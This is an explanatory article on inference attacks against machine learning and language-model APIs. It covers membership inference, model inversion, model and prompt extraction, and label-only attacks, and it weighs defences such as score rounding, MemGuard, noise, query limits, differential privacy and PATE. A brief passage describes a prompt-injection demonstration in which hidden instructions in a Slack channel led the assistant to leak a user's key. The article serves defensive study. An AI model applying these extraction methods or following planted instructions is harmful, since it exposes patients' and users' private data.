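# Limiting sensitive information in AI prompts and API responses to prevent inference attacks

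## What can an attacker learn by querying an AI system?

An inference attack is an attempt to deduce hidden information about data, a prompt or a model from a system's responses. The attacker usually sends queries as a paying customer would, without breaking into anything, and reasons backwards from the answers. Research on these attacks predates chatbots. Dinur and Nissim showed that someone with enough summary statistics about a database could reconstruct the individual records behind them, and Homer and colleagues showed how to tell from genomic statistics whether a particular person's data had gone into them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the field from these beginnings. It also reports that a Census Bureau study of the same danger motivated the use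 of differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the probability of any output, in the 2020 US census.

Training fits a machine learning model to particular records, and its outputs can contain traces of them. A language model can also leak its prompt, which may include an operator's private instructions or a doctor's notes on a patient. Organisations can try to limit these leaks by reducing the amount of sensitive data in prompts and the detail in responses. How much either measure helps depends on how the system turns a query into an answer.

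### From prompt to response

Programs send queries to a hosted model and receive its responses through an API. A request to a language model is a list of messages, each with a role. OpenAI's API reference, for instance, distinguishes "user" messages from "system" or "developer" messages, which carry instructions that the model should follow whatever the user sends. Those instructions make up the system prompt, which users normally do not see. The operator's software may also fetch documents from a database and add them to the request, which is called retrieval. The model receives all of this as one run of text. Vassilev and colleagues point out that instructions and data have no separate channels, and that this causes many of the security problems of language models.

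Software then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in its vocabulary the model computes a raw score, the logit, for how well that token would fit next. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_n)]

Here z_i is the logit of token i, n is the size of the vocabulary, and exp is the exponential function. Suppose that a hospital's assistant has to continue the sentence "The patient's diagnosis is", and that its vocabulary holds only three tokens:

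| Token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Logprob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diabetes | 3.0 | 20.09 | 0.705 | −0.349 |
| asthma | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.260 | −1.349 |
| gout | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.035 | −3.349 |

The last column gives the natural logarithm of each probability, or logprob. Every logprob in the table is its logit minus 3.349, so anyone who sees all the logprobs also knows the logits, apart from one shared constant.

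Next the system draws a token, usually at random in proportion to these probabilities, and adds it to the text. It then runs the model again for the following token, repeating until the model produces a stop marker or the reply reaches a length limit. Some APIs let the caller change the probabilities. Temperature divides all the logits by a chosen number before softmax, so a temperature of 0.5 raises "diabetes" from 71 to 88 percent. Logit bias adds a chosen amount to the logit of a chosen token, so adding 2 to the logit of "asthma" raises its probability from 26 to 72 percent.

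An API response contains more than the generated text. A sample response in OpenAI's documentation includes the reply, the model's name, the creation time, the reason the model stopped, the number of tokens in the prompt (19) and a logprobs field, which is empty. When an API does return logprobs, it commonly gives values for only the K most likely tokens (top-K values). With K set to 2, the caller in the hospital example would see the figures for diabetes and asthma but not gout. An observer may also infer something about what the model processed from side channels, which are incidental features such as the time a reply takes and its size on the network.

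Even if a provider withholds probabilities from its responses, a caller can estimate them by sending the same prompt many times. If the model has a 71% chance of answering "diabetes", a caller who sends the prompt 100 times will get that answer about 71 times, and can use that share to estimate the probability with a typical error of between four and five percentage points. With 10,000 repetitions, the error shrinks to about half a point.

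A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into fixed categories, such as "spam" and "not spam". It commonly computes a raw score, called a logit, for each category, then uses softmax to convert the logits into confidence scores. A service may return only the winning label, or all the scores to many decimal places. Returning all the scores gives the response higher fidelity, meaning that it reflects what the model computed more precisely and completely. High fidelity is sometimes accidental. *Discover AI Model Outputs*, an entry in the ATLAS catalogue of attacks maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, describes attackers who find class scores in API responses or logs although the system does not need them to function.

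### What attackers look for

An attacker's most modest goal is to learn whether a given record was in the training data, which is called membership inference. This alone can be damaging. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a rare disease, confirming that someone's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis. The attack works because training lowers the model's loss, a penalty for wrong or low-confidence answers, on the training records. For a classifier, the loss is usually the negative log probability of the correct category, so a confidence of 0.99 in the right answer gives a loss of 0.01, and a confidence of 0.60 gives a loss of 0.51. Vassilev and colleagues describe a widely used test by Yeom and colleagues that classifies a record as a member if its loss is lower than the average loss on training examples. The test is crude because an easy record will have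 a low loss even if it wasn't in the training data. Confidence scores are useful to an attacker because the loss can be calculated directly from them.

Attribute inference attacks try to uncover an unknown fact about a person. In the classic form, the attacker knows part of a training record, such as a neighbour's age, postcode and occupation, and uses the model's responses to infer a sensitive detail, such as a diagnosis. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) uses the term more broadly, to include cases where someone gives a language model an ordinary photograph and the model works out where it was taken. This works even if the person in the photograph never appeared in the training data, so protecting training records would not prevent it. A related attack, property inference, reveals facts about a dataset as a whole, such as what fraction of the people in it belong to a certain demographic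 group.

In model inversion, an attacker tries to reconstruct sensitive features of the training data from the model's outputs. MITRE's *Invert AI Model* describes attackers doing this with the confidence scores that an API returns. For example, if a face recogniser has one category per person, an image that raises the score for one name will tend to look like that person. Vassilev and colleagues stress that this kind of inversion produces images similar to those in the training set but does not recover the training images themselves. A likeness may still be harmful when the category contains only one person's face.

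Data extraction recovers actual text from a model's training data. Researchers prompted GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with many different openings, collected what it wrote, and used membership inference to pick out the passages that came from its training data. A membership inference method that does well on standard tests may do less well in an extraction attack. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) therefore tests several methods in an extraction pipeline and compares the results with their scores on conventional benchmarks. Prior knowledge helps the attacker a good deal. Vassilev and colleagues report a case in which researchers gave language models a single sentence of a *New York Times* article and recovered further fragments of it step by step.

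In model extraction, an attacker tries to copy a model's parameters, architecture or behaviour. Behaviour is the easiest to copy. The attacker sends many queries and, as MITRE's *Extract AI Model* explains, uses the answers as labels for training a separate model. Training one model on the outputs of another is known as distillation, which also has many legitimate uses. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, used the public interfaces of commercial translation services to build a copy of nearly the same quality. A copy can also help an attacker prepare other attacks. According to MITRE, the Berkeley group used theirs to devise inputs that made the live Google and Systran services drop sentences or produce vulgar output.

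Parameters are harder to extract. Jagielski and colleagues showed that exact extraction is impossible in general, and that even finding a functionally equivalent model is computationally prohibitive in the worst case. Partial extraction is still possible, however. Carlini and colleagues queried commercial language models and found the previously unknown width of their internal representation. They also recovered the final layer, which turns this representation into logits, but only up to symmetries, meaning that some different versions of the layer would have produced the same outputs. Papers differ in what they call "model extraction". *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) includes the extraction of training data and the theft of prompts, whereas most work on classifiers reserves the term for the model's own properties.

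In prompt recovery, an attacker tries to read the hidden text that accompanies a user's message. Vassilev and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small fixed set of queries extracted more than 60 percent of the prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset. If the operator uses retrieval, the same methods can extract database rows or document passages that the model was only supposed to summarise. The attacker doesn't need confidence scores or logprobs, because the secret text is in the reply itself.

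### Whose data is at stake, and who is looking

Several parties are usually involved when a model processes a person's data. For example, a hospital might build an assistant on a language model from an AI company. The AI company, which trained the model and runs it, is the provider. The hospital, which writes the system prompt and connects the patient database, is the operator. A doctor who types a question is the user. The patient the question is about may never use the system, has no account or privacy settings, and may not know the system exists. Mireshghallah and Li call people in that position bystanders.

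Any of the other parties can be the attacker, and so can an outsider. A stranger with an API key may probe the provider's model for training data, and a competitor may want to copy the model. The operator's own users, who have legitimate accounts, may try to read the system prompt. Some attackers send no query at all. In a demonstration that MITRE records, the security firm PromptArmor placed a message with hidden instructions in a public channel of the workplace chat service Slack. When another user in the workspace later asked Slack's AI assistant a question, the assistant retrieved the message and produced a link that would send a key from that user's private channel to the attacker.

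The attacker may also be someone who reads the prompts directly, such as a member of the provider's staff, an intruder or a litigant, without involving the model. Mireshghallah and Li list several such exposures from 2025. In January, security researchers found an open database belonging to the Chinese company DeepSeek with more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories. In February, a breach at OmniGPT, a service that resells access to several models, exposed over 34 million user messages. In May, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted. Short retention periods reduce the risk somewhat, but they have exceptions. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, for example, the company could keep a prompt for up to two years if its safety classifiers flagged it.

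Each of these attackers calls for a different defence. Rounding confidence scores doesn't protect a doctor whose prompts are in a stolen log. If a patient's record was used to train the model, deleting the patient's name from a prompt doesn't protect that patient either. Research has covered these cases unevenly. Mireshghallah and Li examined 1,322 papers on AI privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. Leakage of training data accounted for 48.4 percent of the papers and direct exposure of chats for 43.6 percent, with much of the work on chats focused on private or decentralised computation. Another 2 percent dealt with leakage through agents, which are systems that use tools on a user's behalf.

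Mireshghallah and Li argue that word-for-word leakage from a model's initial, web-scale training is an overstated threat, because models rarely reproduce text that appeared only a few times in so large a collection. Vassilev and colleagues treat it as a current risk and cite extraction from models more recent than GPT-2. The two positions are not far apart, since extraction can be real and still concentrate on repeated text. Mireshghallah and Li also make an exception for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, which often passes over the same records several times and makes memorisation more likely. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own case notes therefore faces a greater risk of leaking its training data than the provider that trained the model on the web.

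### What a defender can limit

A defender can limit how much sensitive data goes into the system, how much detail each response contains, and how many responses any one caller gets.

Of these, only the limit on input works against everyone who reads a prompt, including the provider and a thief, because nobody can recover information from a prompt that never contained it. However, the model loses that information too. A doctor who removes a patient's age and kidney function from a question about dosage will get a worse answer, and the remaining details may still identify the patient.

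How much detail an attacker can get depends on both what the API returns and what it lets the caller control. In Vassilev and colleagues' description of query access, a response may or may not include logprobs, and a caller may or may not be able to set the temperature or add a logit bias. A caller can sometimes use these controls to recover values the API leaves out. In the hospital example, a top-2 list hides the probability of "gout", but a caller who can add 5 to its logit moves it to the top of the list at 84 percent, and can then calculate the original probability from that figure and the size of the bias.

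A cap on the number of responses hinders attacks that need many answers, such as copying a translation service, far more than attacks that may need only one, such as extracting a system prompt. Caps also apply per account, and one attacker can open several accounts.

The measures in MITRE's security catalogue, ATLAS, include redacting sensitive data in prompts and responses, lowering the fidelity of classifier outputs, and limiting the volume and rate of queries. *Input threats*, from the non-profit software security foundation OWASP, also lists rate limits and obscured confidence scores among its controls.

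## Does hiding or rounding confidence scores protect a classifier's training data?

Both catalogues recommend making confidence scores less precise. A classifier tends to be more confident about records from its training data than about new ones, and coarser scores make this difference harder to measure. But the difference remains, and an attacker can measure much of it from the labels alone.

### How scores reveal membership

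The difference in confidence comes largely from overfitting, in which a model fits quirks of its training records that don't carry over to new ones. An overfitted model is usually much more accurate on its training records than on others.

Suppose a hospital's classifier sorts patient records into diabetes, asthma and gout. An attacker holds eight complete records, including the diagnoses, and wants to know which were in the training data.

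| Patient | In the training data? | Score for the true diagnosis | Score to one decimal place | Label returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.99 | 1.0 | correct |
| B | yes | 0.98 | 1.0 | correct |
| C | yes | 0.96 | 1.0 | correct |
| D | yes | 0.93 | 0.9 | correct |
| E | no | 0.97 | 1.0 | correct |
| F | no | 0.88 | 0.9 | correct |
| G | no | 0.71 | 0.7 | correct |
| H | no | 0.32 | 0.3 | wrong |

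The attacker guesses that every patient with a score above 0.90 was in the training data. This is right for seven of the eight patients and wrong only for E, whose case is easy to diagnose. If the hospital returns only the top label and its score, the attack is just as accurate, because the top score is the one in the table for patients A to G, and the wrong label shows that H was not in the training data. Rounding to one decimal place gives D and F the same score, so even the best threshold gets only six patients right. If the hospital returns no scores, the attacker can only guess that correctly labelled patients were in the training data, which is right for five.

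Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, call this last method the gap attack. When half the records are members, its accuracy depends only on the gap between the model's accuracy on training records and on new ones:

attack accuracy = 1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2

The hospital's classifier correctly labels all four training records and three of the four others, so the formula gives 1/2 + (1 − 0.75)/2 = 0.625, or five out of eight. The formula doesn't use confidence scores, so rounding them cannot lower the attacker's accuracy below this figure.

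With precise scores, an attacker can do better than using a single threshold for every record. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) describes an attack that trains a regression model on confidence scores to set a separate threshold for each record, based on the false-alarm rate the attacker will accept. Withholding the scores makes this kind of attack much harder.

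### What coarser scores achieved in experiments

Research on membership inference against classifiers began with *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri et al., 2016). An attacker doesn't know what scores a model will produce for the records it was trained on. Shokri and colleagues therefore trained "shadow models" to imitate the target, using data they had chosen, so they knew which records were members of each shadow model's training set. They then trained an attack model to tell members from non-members by the shadow models' scores, and applied it to the target's scores.

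They also tested several ways of making the scores less informative, using one model trained on shopping records and another trained on Texas hospital stays. Half of the test records came from the model's training data, so random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| What the model returned | Attack accuracy, shopping (%) | Attack accuracy, hospital (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All scores | 92 | 83 |
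| Three highest scores | 92 | 83 |
| Highest score only | 89 | 82 |
| All scores, finer rounding | 92 | 83 |
| All scores, coarser rounding | 89 | 81 |
| All scores, raised temperature | 88 | 79 |
| All scores, temperature raised further | 84 | 76 |
| Label only | 66 | 73 |

None of these measures reduced the classifier's accuracy, but most barely affected the attack. Raising the softmax temperature flattens the scores. At a temperature of 5, scores of 71, 26 and 4 percent become 42, 35 and 23. The order stays the same, and an attacker who knows the temperature can recover the original scores if the flattened ones have enough decimal places. Only removing the scores weakened the attack substantially, and it still did clearly better than chance. The attack was designed to use scores, so its results with labels alone are weak evidence of what an attack designed for labels could do.

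Rounding had looked more promising against model inversion. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) trained face recognisers on photographs of 40 people. Their attack started from a blank image and repeatedly adjusted its pixels to raise the score for a chosen person's name. Online workers then had to match each resulting image to one of five photographs or report that the person wasn't there. For the simplest recogniser, the workers were right 75 percent of the time overall, and identified the person in up to 87 percent of the cases where that person's photograph was present.

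This attack used the model's internals to calculate how each pixel affected the score. An outsider can estimate these effects by changing pixels slightly and comparing the scores. This takes roughly 20,000 queries per step for images of about 10,000 pixels. Fredrikson and colleagues found that an attack done this way took about a minute against the simplest recogniser, but would take 50 to 80 days against each of the two more complex ones. Rounding interferes with the estimates because a small change to a pixel usually moves the score by less than the rounding step, so the attacker sees no change. With scores rounded to the nearest 0.05, the attack produced no recognisable face, and at 0.1 it produced no image.

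Fredrikson and colleagues warned that they hadn't tried adapting their attack to rounded scores. Seven years later, Kahla, Chen and colleagues reconstructed faces without any scores (*Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*, 2022). Their method checks which labels the model returns at points on a sphere around a candidate image, and uses them to estimate the direction towards the centre of the target person's category. It outperformed an existing black-box attack that assumed more knowledge of the model, and performed nearly as well as an attack with full access to the model's internals.

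Scores also make a model easier to copy, and a copy can expose training data, since some kinds of model store training records among their parameters. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, exploited the simple structure of logistic regression. For two classes, the score p for an input x satisfies

ln[p/(1 − p)] = w·x + b

where w is a list of unknown weights, one per input feature, and b is an unknown constant. Each query therefore gives one linear equation, and a model with d features can be solved with d + 1 queries. A similar attack on a model with more than two classes, which they had trained on Amazon's service, took 650 queries, 70 seconds and seven cents. The copy agreed with the original on every input they tested.

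Rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on these equation-solving attacks. Rounding to two or three weakened them, but they still did far better than attacks that used only labels. Attacks on decision trees were more sensitive, and rounding to three or four places severely undermined them for most of the trees tested. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the scores altogether, they could still copy multiclass regression models with over 99.9 percent agreement, but needed about 100 times as many queries, or 26,000 on average. Copying small neural networks with 99.2 percent agreement on test data took an average of 108,200 queries, and the researchers doubted that making so many queries would save an attacker any money.

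### MemGuard

Rounding applies the same rule to every score, regardless of what an attacker could infer from it. *MemGuard* (Jia et al., 2019) describes a more targeted defence. The defender trains a classifier to guess, as an attacker would, whether a record was in the training data, then looks for a small change to the scores that leaves this classifier unable to tell, without changing the top label. MemGuard adds this noise to a response with a probability calculated to keep the distortion of the scores within a set limit. An operator can add MemGuard to a finished model without retraining, and it outperformed earlier defences in the paper's tests.

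Song and Mittal pointed out in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) that those tests were too easy to pass because they left out strategic adversaries, who know about the defence and adjust to it. The attackers had tuned their methods on undefended models, where members have high scores, and then applied them to scores that MemGuard had altered.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues raise the more basic problem that MemGuard never changes the label, so it cannot affect an attack that looks only at labels. They call all defences of this kind, including rounding and top-K output, "confidence masking". They also suggest checking score-based attacks against the gap attack. A service that returns scores also reveals the label, so an attacker who has both should do at least as well as the gap attack. If a defence appears to push a score-based attack well below that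 level, the attack was probably a poor test of the defence.

### Measuring confidence from labels alone

Label-only attacks work without confidence scores. The attacker makes small changes to a record and measures how much it can change before the model gives it a different label. Training records tend to keep the same label through larger changes than other records do.

In two-class logistic regression, this measure is exactly as informative as the score. The two classes meet at a boundary where w·x + b = 0, and the distance of a record from that boundary is

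distance = ln[p/(1 − p)] / ‖w‖

Here ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, which is the same for every record, so ranking records by distance gives the same order as ranking them by score. A record with a score of 0.93 is almost three times as far from the boundary as one with a score of 0.71. An attacker can estimate the distance by adding random noise to a record many times and counting how often the label changes. Noise that changes the label of the 0.71 record in 16 percent of attempts would change the label of the 0.93 record in about 0.2 percent.

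Deep neural networks have curved decision boundaries, but they behave roughly like linear models close to the data, so Choquette-Choo and colleagues expected the method to work on them too. They tested it on models trained on hospital stays, purchases, location check-ins and census records, adding noise to numerical features and randomly flipping yes-or-no ones. Each attack used 10,000 queries. They then repeated the tests with the strongest form of MemGuard, which could change the scores in any way that kept the predicted label the same.

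| Dataset | Gap attack (%) | Attack using scores (%) | Attack using scores, with MemGuard (%) | Label-only noise attack, with or without MemGuard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas hospital stays | 73.9 | 84.0 | 50.0 | 80.3 |
| Shopping | 67.1 | 86.1 | 50.0 | 87.4 |
| Locations | 72.1 | 92.6 | 50.0 | 89.2 |
| Census | 58.7 | 59.9 | 50.0 | 58.7 |

MemGuard reduced the score-based attack to chance but had no effect on the label-only attack. Shokri and colleagues' earlier attack reached only 66 percent with labels alone, about the same as the gap attack here. The noise attack reached 87 percent on models trained in the same way on the shopping data, so most of the apparent protection from label-only output existed only because the earlier attack was weak.

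On images, Choquette-Choo and colleagues measured the distance to the boundary more precisely by starting from a misclassified image and moving along the boundary towards the target. Against a model trained on the CIFAR-100 image collection, this attack was 88.0 percent accurate, compared with 88.1 percent for the attack using scores. Combining it with small shifts of the image raised its accuracy to 89.2 percent. Li and Zhang also found that members lie farther from the boundary than non-members in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2021). Their label-only attacks bypassed most of the defences they tested and sometimes beat attacks that used scores.

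Hiding the scores makes an attack slower and more expensive. Some versions of Shokri and colleagues' attack needed only one query to the target for each record, whereas the boundary attack on images needed about 2,500 to match an attack that used scores. At the prices Choquette-Choo and colleagues cite, those queries cost about 25 cents per record. This might deter someone who wants to check a million people, but not someone interested in a particular patient. Even with fewer than 100 queries, label-only attacks still beat the gap attack by four percentage points.

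These experiments mostly involved small training sets and heavily overfitted models, where membership inference was already known to work. The census model, which was not badly overfitted, leaked little through either its scores or its labels.

### Label-only attacks since 2025

Later attacks need fewer queries. *Res-MIA* (2026) describes one, You Only Query Once, that uses a carefully constructed variation of the record and needs far fewer queries than earlier label-only methods. The paper also points out that the whole approach is limited because the attacker must be able to produce meaningful variations. Shifting a photograph by a few pixels is easy, but how to make a small change to some other kinds of record is less obvious.

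An attacker can also shift effort from querying the target to preparing the attack. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) uses as one of its two baselines a label-only attack that trains 256 reference models on a pool of 16,000 samples before testing any record. An attacker with enough computing power and similar data can do this training out of the operator's sight, where query limits have no effect.

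Label-only attacks are harder to carry out against language models. The nearest thing to a label is the generated text, and earlier attacks worked well on fine-tuning data but had little effect on the data used for a model's initial training. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (He et al., 2025) presents an attack called PETAL, which compares the tokens a model generates with those in the text being tested. The closer a generated token is in meaning to the real one, the higher the probability the model is likely to have given the real token. PETAL uses these estimates to work out how predictable the whole text is for the model, and it classifies unusually predictable texts as part of the training data.

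On five open models, PETAL performed about as well as advanced attacks that used the logits. This shows that hiding the logits gives little protection against the attacks tested. PETAL may still be unreliable, because the logit-based attacks may themselves be weak on models trained on huge collections of text. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) argues that testing single passages is too narrow. It tries to determine from generated text whether a model's training data covered a particular entity, which is closer to what someone with a privacy or copyright complaint wants to know.

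### Reducing the leak itself

To get below the accuracy of the gap attack, a defender has to change the model. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017), by Yeom and colleagues, linked overfitting to leakage both mathematically and in experiments. The same link appears in the shopping data, which Shokri and colleagues used to train models on Google's prediction service. The models sorted customers into between 2 and 100 categories, and all of them were almost perfect on their training records. Accuracy on new records fell from 98 percent with two categories to 66 percent with 100. Over the same range, the attack's guesses that a record was in the training data went from 50.5 to 93.5 percent correct.

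Besides overfitting, the type and structure of a model affect how much it retains about individual records. A model trained on Amazon's service had a larger gap between training and test accuracy than Google's 100-category model, but leaked less.

The usual remedy for overfitting is regularization. One common form, L2 regularization, penalizes large parameters, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. In Shokri and colleagues' tests, a moderate penalty raised the shopping model's accuracy on new records from 66 to 72 percent and cut the attack's accuracy from 92 to 77 percent. A stronger penalty cut the attack's accuracy to 53 percent, close to chance, but also lowered the model's accuracy to 63 percent. On the hospital data, a penalty strong enough to cut the attack's accuracy to 52 percent lowered the model's accuracy much more, from 55 to 35 percent.

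Some methods that reduce overfitting can make leakage worse. Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained image classifiers on shifted copies of each picture, a standard technique called data augmentation. With shifts of up to five pixels, accuracy on new images rose from 49.7 to 58.7 percent, and the gap between accuracy on training images and on new ones narrowed. An attack using confidence scores became less accurate, as expected. But an attack that queried the model with the same shifted copies became more accurate, because the model had learned to recognise those copies too.

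Of the defences they compared, only strong L2 regularization and differentially private training, which limits the influence of any one record on the model, consistently reduced membership inference. Both made the classifier noticeably less accurate. When they relaxed the private training enough to match an undefended model's accuracy, its formal privacy guarantee became almost meaningless. The best compromise was to start from a model trained on non-private data and use private training only for the sensitive records, which reduced leakage with little loss of accuracy.

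Average attack accuracy can also hide serious leaks. If a defence protects 99 patients and exposes the hundredth, whose illness is unusual, its average will still look good. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, criticise earlier evaluations for overlooking the most vulnerable records, using weak attacks and omitting comparisons with practical forms of differential privacy. Choquette-Choo and colleagues had tested unusual records separately and found that attacks on them succeeded more often than attacks on records in general, except against models trained with strong L2 regularization or differential privacy.

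## Can added noise or query limits stop an attacker who keeps asking?

Random noise hides a confidence score from someone who asks once, but an attacker who repeats the query can average out independent noise. Suppose the hospital's classifier gives a diagnosis a score of 0.93, and the operator adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every response. One response might be 0.81 and the next 0.98. The average of k responses has a standard deviation of only 0.1/√k. After 100 queries, the standard deviation is 0.01, and the attacker can easily tell 0.93 from 0.88.

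Databases have the same weakness. *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who asks a lender how many customers in a group have a certain loan status, then asks again with one named customer left out. If the answers are exact, the difference between them reveals that customer's status. Noise hides the difference in a single pair of answers, but averaging many pairs reveals it.

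### Reusing the same noise

The operator can instead fix the noise for each query, so that the same question always gets the same answer and the attacker gains nothing by repeating it. The attacker then has to vary the question to draw fresh noise, while keeping the true answer the same or nearly so. With the hospital's classifier, changing a patient's weight from 70.0 to 70.1 kilograms would barely move the true score. In a database, "older than 64" and "at least 65" select the same people if ages are whole numbers.

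The German startup Aircloak built a commercial database system, Diffix, with defences against such tricks. Diffix derived part of the noise from the records a query matched, so rewordings of a question shared that part. It also added noise for every condition in the query, which made answers noisier for attackers who picked out people one by one, and it refused many kinds of query. Aircloak ran contests that paid researchers to attack the system. In the first, Cohen and Nissim found a single condition that selected about half the records more or less at random, and they correctly determined the loan status of all 455 people they targeted. Aircloak banned conditions of that type. In 2020 Dick, Joseph and Schutzman found another way to select random-looking groups and recovered a yes-or-no column with over 95 percent accuracy. Aircloak then restricted the query language again.

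### When accurate answers add up to the whole dataset

Both attacks apply a result from Dinur and Nissim's *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (2003). In the paper's setup, a database holds one secret bit for each of n people, such as whether a patient has a certain disease. The attacker can choose a group and ask how many people in it have the disease, and every answer is within some error E of the true count.

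*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the simplest version of the attack. The attacker asks for a count over each of the 2ⁿ possible groups of n people, then looks for any list of secrets that fits every answer to within E, the maximum error. Such a list can be wrong about at most 4E people. If it were wrong about more, over 2E of the mistakes would be in the same direction, for example sick people listed as healthy. For the group made up of exactly those people, the true count and the list's count would then differ by more than 2E. But the attacker has already asked about that group, and both counts must be within E of the answer, so they can differ by at most 2E. In a hospital with 1,000 patients and errors of up to 50, the attacker's list is therefore correct for at least 800.

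No attacker can ask 2¹⁰⁰⁰ questions, but when the answers are more accurate, the attacker needs only a number of random questions roughly proportional to n. The attacker can then efficiently find a list that fits the answers using linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of inequalities. The number of mistakes in that list is at most a constant times E², so the attack works when E is well below √n. For 10,000 patients, √n is 100, so an operator who keeps every error well under 100, or 1 percent of the total, is exposed.

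Larger errors block this attack but don't necessarily protect anyone. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an operator who computes all answers from a random half of the records. No attacker can recover the other half, but the answers may reveal everything about the people whose records were used.

The theorem is about counts, and a classifier's scores are not counts of training records, so the theorem can't be used to work out how many predictions an AI provider can safely return. It does show that a little noise can't protect a dataset against unlimited questions, and it led to a definition of privacy that takes the number of questions into account.

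### Differential privacy and its budget

Let M be a randomised system, D and D′ two datasets that differ in one person's record, and O any set of possible outputs. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such choice,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions, often set below one divided by the number of records. With δ = 0 and ε = 0.1, including a patient's record can make an output at most 10.5 percent more likely. An attacker who was 50 percent sure that the patient was in the data can become at most 52.5 percent sure after seeing the output. That maximum rises to 73 percent at ε = 1 and 99.995 percent at ε = 10.

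The Laplace mechanism is a standard way to meet the definition. The operator works out the sensitivity of a query, which is the most that one record can change the true answer, and adds noise x drawn with probability density

exp(−|x|/b) / 2b, where b = sensitivity/ε

Adding or removing one patient changes a count by at most 1, so the count's sensitivity is 1. If the added noise follows a Laplace distribution with scale b = 1/ε, shifting the distribution by 1 changes its height at any point by at most a factor of e^(1/b), which is e^ε. At ε = 0.1, b is 10 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 14.

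The privacy losses from separate answers add up, which is called composition. If an operator answers 100 queries at ε = 0.1 each, the total under the basic rule is ε = 10. An attacker who asks for the same count 100 times can still average the answers to reduce the noise from 14 to 1.4, but differential privacy counts the privacy loss from every answer toward the total. To keep the total at 1, the operator would have to answer each query at ε = 0.01, with noise of about 141.

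Basic composition is pessimistic because it assumes that every answer leaks as much as possible in the same direction. In *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016) use a stronger theorem to lower the total for 100 answers with an ε of 0.1 each from 10 to 5.80, in exchange for a δ of 0.00001. Later accounting methods, such as Rényi differential privacy, are often tighter. They measure the loss in other units and convert it to ε at the end. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026) warn in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* that different ways of doing this can give substantially different figures for the same system.

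### Noise once, or noise in every answer

Differentially private training adds noise while the model is being trained. Anything computed from a differentially private result has the same guarantee, a property called post-processing, so the finished model can answer unlimited queries without using more of the privacy budget. Private prediction instead leaves the underlying models unprotected and adds randomness to their answers. This suits a hosted service, whose users never see the parameters, but every answer uses some of the budget. When the budget runs out, the operator has to stop answering from the private data.

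Papernot and colleagues combined noise and query limits in PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles). They split the sensitive data into 250 separate parts and trained a "teacher" model on each. To label a new example, the system collects a vote from every teacher, adds Laplace noise to the vote counts, and releases only the label with the highest noisy count. Each record is in only one part, so changing it can change only one teacher's vote.

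Suppose 180 of the hospital's 250 teachers vote for diabetes, 50 for asthma and 20 for gout. With the noise scale of 20 that Papernot and colleagues used, diabetes still wins more than 99 percent of the time, whichever way one teacher votes. If the vote is 130 for diabetes and 120 for asthma, asthma wins about 38 percent of the time. Agreement among the teachers therefore makes an answer more accurate and less revealing about any one record. Papernot and colleagues reduced the total for 100 answers from 5.80 to 2.04 by accounting for how strongly the teachers agreed.

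The teachers labeled a limited number of nonsensitive examples, which were then used to train a "student" model. Users can query only the student, not the teachers. They can query it without limit, or even inspect its parameters, because the privacy loss stopped growing when the teachers finished labeling.

| Images | Teacher answers | Total ε | Student's accuracy (%) | Accuracy without privacy (%) |
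|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100 | 2.04 | 98.00 | 99.18 |
| Handwritten digits | 1,000 | 8.03 | 98.10 | 99.18 |
| House numbers | 500 | 5.04 | 82.72 | 92.80 |
| House numbers | 1,000 | 8.19 | 90.66 | 92.80 |

The method needs suitable public data for the student and enough private data to train 250 useful teachers. It works best on easy tasks, where teachers each trained on a small part of the data still agree.

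Dwork and Feldman (2018), in *Privacy-preserving Prediction*, studied what it costs to answer users directly. Their definition applies to the whole exchange, including cases where an attacker chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers. Their basic scheme also trains models on separate parts of the data, but it picks the winning label by a soft majority vote. In the standard form of this vote, the probability of a label is proportional to exp(ε × votes/2), where ε is the budget for that answer. With the hospital's 180, 50 and 20 votes and a total ε of 1 shared equally among all answers, the result depends heavily on how many answers the operator wants to give:

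| Answers sharing the budget | Chance that the system returns "diabetes" (%) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 99.8 |
| 100 | 51 |
| 1,000 | 35 |

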